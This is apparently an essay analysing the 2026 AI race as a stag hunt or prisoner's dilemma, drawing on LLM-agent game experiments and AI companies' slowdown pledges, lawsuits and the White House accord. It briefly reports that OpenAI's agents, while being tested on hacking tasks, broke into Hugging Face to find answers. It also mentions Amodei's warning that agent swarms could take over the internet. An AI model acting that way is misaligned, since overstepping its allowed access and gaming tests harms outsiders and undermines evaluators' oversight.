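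A model can make legal moves without understanding the game. In a detailed comprehension test by Pham and colleagues, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those about how a round would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. Changing the description of a company's executive from cautious to risk-taking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference.

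In another experiment, an effect of wording could easily be mistaken for a strategic effect of communication. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. The payoffs were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and any attack ended the game. Agents attacked in 65 percent of games without messages and in 42.5 percent of games in which they could exchange public messages. Most of this drop must have come from telling agents about the messages rather than from their reading them, because nearly all the attacks came in the first period and agents could read each other's messages only from the second.

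### Ten agents hunting stag

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play a stag hunt for 20 rounds. A hare was worth 12, a share of the stag was worth 20, and a failed stag hunt earned 0. The hunt failed unless all ten took part. They required all ten because the model coordinated too easily when fewer were enough. With these payoffs, an agent should hunt stag only if it is at least 60 percent sure that all nine others will do the same, which means about 94 percent sure of each if they decide independently.

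After each round, every agent learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had hunted hare. The experiment also varied the number of links that let one agent see what another had chosen in past rounds, from none to all 90 possible among ten agents.

Ilami and Heydari report the group's total earnings, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before, but they don't report how often the hunt succeeded. On this measure, ten agents who always hunted stag would earn 2,566, and ten who always hunted hare would earn 1,540. The groups averaged 2,082 with no links and 2,408 with all 90. A successful round earns the group 200 points and a failed one earns between 12 and 120, so the hunt must have succeeded in 53 to 80 percent of rounds with no links and 85 to 93 percent with all 90. These percentages, like the totals, give earlier rounds more weight.

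Seeing more of the others' choices may not have caused this improvement. Each level had only twelve runs, and earnings showed no significant trend as the number of links rose. Between a random run without links and a random run with all 90, the one without links is slightly more likely to have earned more. A few groups that did very badly probably pulled down the average for runs without links.

Ilami and Heydari conclude that this model reaches the good equilibrium under almost any arrangement, but the result looks more fragile in their own figures. Groups with 25 links throughout earned an average of 1,857. Groups that got the same total information, but most of it late in the game, earned an average of 1,247, less than if they had hunted hares from the start. The difference was not statistically significant, but an average that low means many hunts failed.

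An agent was about 66 percentage points more likely to hunt stag if all the agents it could observe had hunted stag in the previous round than if none had. This was the strongest such effect in any of the six games the researchers tried, and it makes the agents' choices strategic complements. But every agent already knew how many had hunted hare, and the payoffs depend only on that number, so the agents seem to have been copying the ones they could see more than working out whether the hunt would succeed.

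Copying can also spread bad behavior. In a public goods game, each agent earns more by keeping its tokens than by contributing them. When agents played this game, average group earnings fell from 9,299 with no links between agents to 5,514 with all 90 links, because agents imitated each other's low contributions. If AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, letting them watch each other could spread racing unless they can also punish it.

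### Stakes, secrets and memorized games

A language model may do well in a stag hunt because its training data included discussions of stag hunts. Ilami and Heydari named the game in their instructions and told the agents that everyone would earn "far more" by coordinating on stag. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, only one of which differs from Skyrms's example.

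Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, found that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved textbook games perfectly but solved only 34 percent of unnamed games with two choices per player, even counting the best of four attempts at each. Always picking the option with the least bad worst outcome solved 72 percent. In these games one player's gain is the other's loss, and larger models may reason better. Still, the gap between textbook and unnamed games shows that success on a famous game is weak evidence of strategic skill.

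The AI race is less familiar, so models are less likely to have memorized an answer to it. But a model trained to avoid harm may choose "Safe" over "Unsafe" because of the name. Pham and colleagues replaced the words with the letters P and Q. They found that the story around the game changed the small Qwen model's choices when P stood for Safe but not when Q did, although the payoffs were the same.

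The human experiment avoids the problem of memorized answers but differs from a real race in other ways. The prize was £2, while a developer could gain or lose billions, and larger stakes might make people either more careful or more competitive. Participants knew the exact formula for the risk and could see their rival's progress after every round, whereas developers disagree about the risk and can keep their best models secret. The players also had no regulator, could not talk to each other and could not stop, since even choosing Safe moved a company forward.

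The human results are most useful for checking what race models assume about behavior. People who knew the risk exactly played Unsafe just as often when its maximum rose from 60 to 90 percent, whereas the models often predict a sharp change once the danger passes some threshold. A plan that relies on developers slowing down as they learn more about the danger needs some reason to expect them to respond more strongly than these participants did.

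The experiments with language models are better evidence about AI agents than about AI company executives. People already use these agents in groups, so whether agents copy each other's risky choices matters in itself. However, the results apply only to the models and instructions tested.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns to their game. Another useful change would be to let one company's setback wipe out its rival's earnings too, so that staying just behind a reckless rival would no longer be safe.

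## What AI companies did in 2026

During 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies repeatedly said that they wanted the industry to slow down together. A developer in a stag hunt would say this sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, because it gains most if its rivals stop and it doesn't. The sacrifices that companies made without waiting for their rivals are better evidence of their motives, but a sacrifice can reassure rivals only if they can see it.

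| 2026 | Step | Depends on rivals? | Cost to the company | Can rivals check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis and Amodei favour a pause if all join | Yes | None | Nothing to check |
| July | Employees call for tools to slow AI | Yes | Little | Nothing to check |
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some training | No | Lost training time | Hardly |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators | No | Some loss of secrecy | Yes |
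| 12–13 September | Rivals endorse a slower pace | Mostly | None | Nothing to check |
| 29 September | Six executives sign a White House accord | No | Audits | Only in part |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | No | At least six weeks | Hardly |

### Conditional promises

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said they would favour a pause if everyone joined. That condition is demanding because a single refusal would leave everyone else free to continue.

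In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In a stag hunt, a hunter might do this because he had stopped trusting his companions or because he had never wanted the stag. By June the company had made a new pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article, dismisses this as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

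In July, OpenAI tested an unreleased model on hacking tasks. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for answers to the tasks. Late that month, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief. The statement said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI, because those means did not yet exist (Fortune, 2026).

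The signers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That pressure exists in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, though Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took it as a sign of the latter. The request for help from governments also fits both games, because players in a stag hunt want a way to check on each other and players in a prisoner's dilemma want a rule that binds them all. Most signers were also speaking for themselves. An engineer who thinks AI could kill him may be in a stag hunt while his employer, which weighs profits against the danger, is not.

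In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, while Meta sped up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

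OpenAI was therefore willing to stop some work without a promise from Meta. But its own agents had caused the break-in, and it needed to secure its systems before they caused another. Even a company that cared nothing about its rivals' safety would have had reason to pause. The episode shows that a developer will slow down when it expects an accident to harm the developer itself, but it is little evidence of how a developer would treat a danger it shares with everyone else.

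### Amodei's appeal and the replies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's might take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

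Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and did so without waiting for anyone else.

Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the appeal within about a day. None of them named a rate of progress, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that executives give up nothing by making such endorsements. The column recounts that in August the heads of SpaceXAI, Meta and Nvidia telephoned President Trump and stopped a plan for an industry body that would regulate its own members. Musk's later statement that "Dario is right" is hard to reconcile with that call.

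Unlike private assurances, the endorsements were public, so each executive knew that the others had heard them. In Cooper's laboratory games, two-way messages of this kind led nine in ten pairs to cooperate. But those players had promised one definite action, whereas a company can release a new model every month and still say that it is pacing itself. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure where the frontier is, and if he is right, nobody can tell when a company has broken its promise.

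The promise about evaluators was more specific, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. A company that copies a practice to hire better engineers doesn't need to trust anybody. However, this can work only for practices that cost less than the recruits are worth, and a long slowdown could cost far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic leads the race to the top by also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do both.

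Other critics asked why the companies needed anyone's help to slow down. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the two leading developers could do so without permission and that the threat of lawsuits already gave them reason to be careful. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also notes that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but lists competition at home, competition with China and the pursuit of profit as obstacles.

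A hunter is always free to stay at his post alone, so a company's freedom to slow down doesn't show that slowing down is sensible. Lawsuits are also an imperfect substitute for restraint. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, whose losses its customers had no reason to consider, and courts can award damages only after the harm is done. Sacks's point is stronger against a company that claims it can do nothing until Washington acts. Altman seemed to concede this when he said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation.

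### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money because of it, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs pointed to the July statement and to the endorsements of Amodei's essay. According to Hindustan Times' *Violates antitrust laws*, they objected to collective restraint, which they called a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself.

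American antitrust law bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Lawfare warns that courts might condemn a pause that works like a detailed agreement about when rivals will release products. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Specifying those details would let companies rely on a pause but could also make it illegal.

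If the plaintiffs are right, the law allows a developer to slow down alone but not to obtain the assurance from others that would make slowing down safe. Three executives publicly praised a plan, but none of them named a rate of progress, so their praise is both weak evidence that the companies had agreed to slow down and weak assurance that they would.

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter even clearly helpful collaboration, such as joint safety testing. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A statute that limited every company's speed would avoid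 the antitrust question, because companies can obey the same law without making any agreement with each other.

### The White House accord

A few days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. But on 29 September he signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports.

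Each company promised to monitor what its models could do and whether they behaved as intended, including whether they hacked into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and a committee of the company's board would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the principle behind this, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

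None of these four layers limits how fast a company may advance. The accord is also voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, which weakens the accord as a way to reassure rivals. The accord also names no common auditor or test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass their audits while meeting very different standards. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could eventually make their audits comparable.

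At the signing, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place. A government that believes this expects to lose everything if it pauses alone. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a winner-take-all contest also leaves the least room for a joint pause between equals.

### New models and a delayed one

The companies kept releasing models through the autumn. OpenAI had announced Astra shortly before Amodei's first essay, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

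These releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise, since Amodei had said that pacing did not mean an end to training or progress. It is more awkward for him that Anthropic was accelerating while he, its chief executive, asked the industry to slow down. The research organization METR examined the company from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This acceleration is consistent both with waiting for rivals to join a slowdown and with never intending to stop.

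On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic was also holding back some frontier models from general release until it could better detect misuse. For 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

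Unlike the June pledge, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model did not depend on what rivals did. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could halve it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company also moved dozens of staff to safety and security work and began to move over a hundred more, although smaller research projects continued.

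The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks the delay does much less to slow the technology. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he suspects is slightly too low. Most of the research that produces better models continues while the big training run waits. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

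Both men could be right. A late product can lose a company weeks of sales even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. For reassurance, the delay's cost to Anthropic matters more than how much it improves safety. Under Kydd's theory of costly concessions, the step must also be one that a determined racer would not take. But a determined racer would also want to protect its next model from thieves, since a stolen model would help its rivals catch up. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, which suggests that investors did not expect a heavy loss. Some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock because it was joining a major index.

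On the same day, OpenAI published the statement *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, and safety conditions that a company must meet before it passes each new level of capability. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. One would expect this complaint from a player in an assurance game. But the statement contains no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement, so it does not commit OpenAI to a particular action.

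### What rivals can see

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the actual one. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The claim has some independent support, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and false statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches accepts on this basis that Anthropic probably moved something. A rival deciding whether to slow down in response would still want better evidence.

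On 18 November, Altman was asked whether Anthropic was developing AI safely. He said that he didn't know and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI has started to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a rough common scale of progress. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports.

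Embedded evaluators are the main answer to this problem. Anthropic has begun to work with them, and in November OpenAI announced that it was bringing in teams from METR and Apollo Research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this access helps because it shortens the time a company can race unseen. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this time is now about twelve weeks. METR published its estimate on 5 November, so a rival would have learned only then of a sprint that began in mid-August. Permanent evaluators could report sooner.

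The evaluators' independence is in dispute. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government. An AI company invites its own evaluators and keeps a limited right to redact their findings. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also points to personal and financial ties between METR's funders and Anthropic. Evaluators still have some use, because a report that a company dislikes, such as one showing that it is accelerating, is more credible than a favorable one. But rivals would have more reason to rely on evaluators appointed and paid by a public authority.

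### The cartel objection

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply with regulations that would ruin a newcomer. The technology entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, whom Freedom Bunker quotes, likewise thinks that regulating the most advanced developers would let those developers write the rules and keep new competitors out. Slowing down might also make companies profitable sooner, since each new model costs more than the last and they would no longer be trying to outspend each other.

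A cartel of this kind would be a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier race example, without the risk of disaster, two racers get 50 each, a lone racer gets 90 and a company that pauses alone gets 10. If slowing down saves a company 10 in computing costs, a joint pause is worth 60 to each. Both prefer that to a race, but either would do better by racing while the other paused. Companies that wanted a slowdown for the profits would therefore need somebody to punish cheats.

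Amodei asks for both inspection, which could be enough in a stag hunt, and binding rules, so his proposals don't show which game he thinks he is in. He wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, and to let regulators block dangerous models. Anthropic's lobbying was less ambitious. A draft bill it had pitched to Congress, which became public in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only if a disaster of a specified scale was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules, which the proposals in Amodei's November essay would mostly leave in place.

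The economist Alex Tabarrok answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and voters are suspicious of the companies. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic in March, which a captured government would be unlikely to do. Nvidia's Huang, who sells chips to the whole industry, disagrees that it should slow down. He would have reason to oppose either a cartel among his customers or a sincere slowdown, since both could reduce his orders. Even a sincere slowdown could protect the incumbents from competition, so the effect on newcomers matters whatever Amodei's motives are.

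### Whether China would slow down too

Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Many critics of pacing go further and assume that Chinese companies would continue at full speed and overtake any American company that slowed down. On that view, an agreement among American companies to slow down would only help Chinese companies outside the agreement build powerful AI first.

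In an article on how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, disputes the assumption. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and the article calls the way their developers keep up "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. One method is distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese developers can also copy proven techniques and buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old.

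The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. By one estimate, distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on American computing power to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

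If this is correct, an American pause is partly self-enforcing, and the United States can risk one with less trust in China. In the race example with a 60 percent risk of disaster, a developer that pauses alone gets a payoff of 4, and the critical belief is 0.53. If its rival's dependence raised that payoff to 12, the critical belief would fall to 0.36.

Reducing distillation would weaken this link. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Safeguards that good would leave Chinese companies further behind but also less dependent on American progress, and so less likely to slow down with it. The type of delay also matters, because Anthropic has postponed a model that nobody can copy yet, and Chinese companies can still learn from the models it released in the autumn.

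Lifland doubts that the American lead is long enough in any case. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. The pause would be a costly signal that the United States could reverse, and its value depends on whether the Chinese government would see it as good faith or as a chance to catch up.

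Amodei would start with narrower agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and considers a limit on self-improving AI much harder to reach. The New Indian Express explains part of the difficulty by comparison with arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

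Amodei also wants the United States to tighten its chip export controls while it negotiates, which makes his offer of restraint less reassuring to Beijing. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared his plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The two governments have since taken a smaller step towards cooperation, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither side can use it to check how fast the other is advancing.
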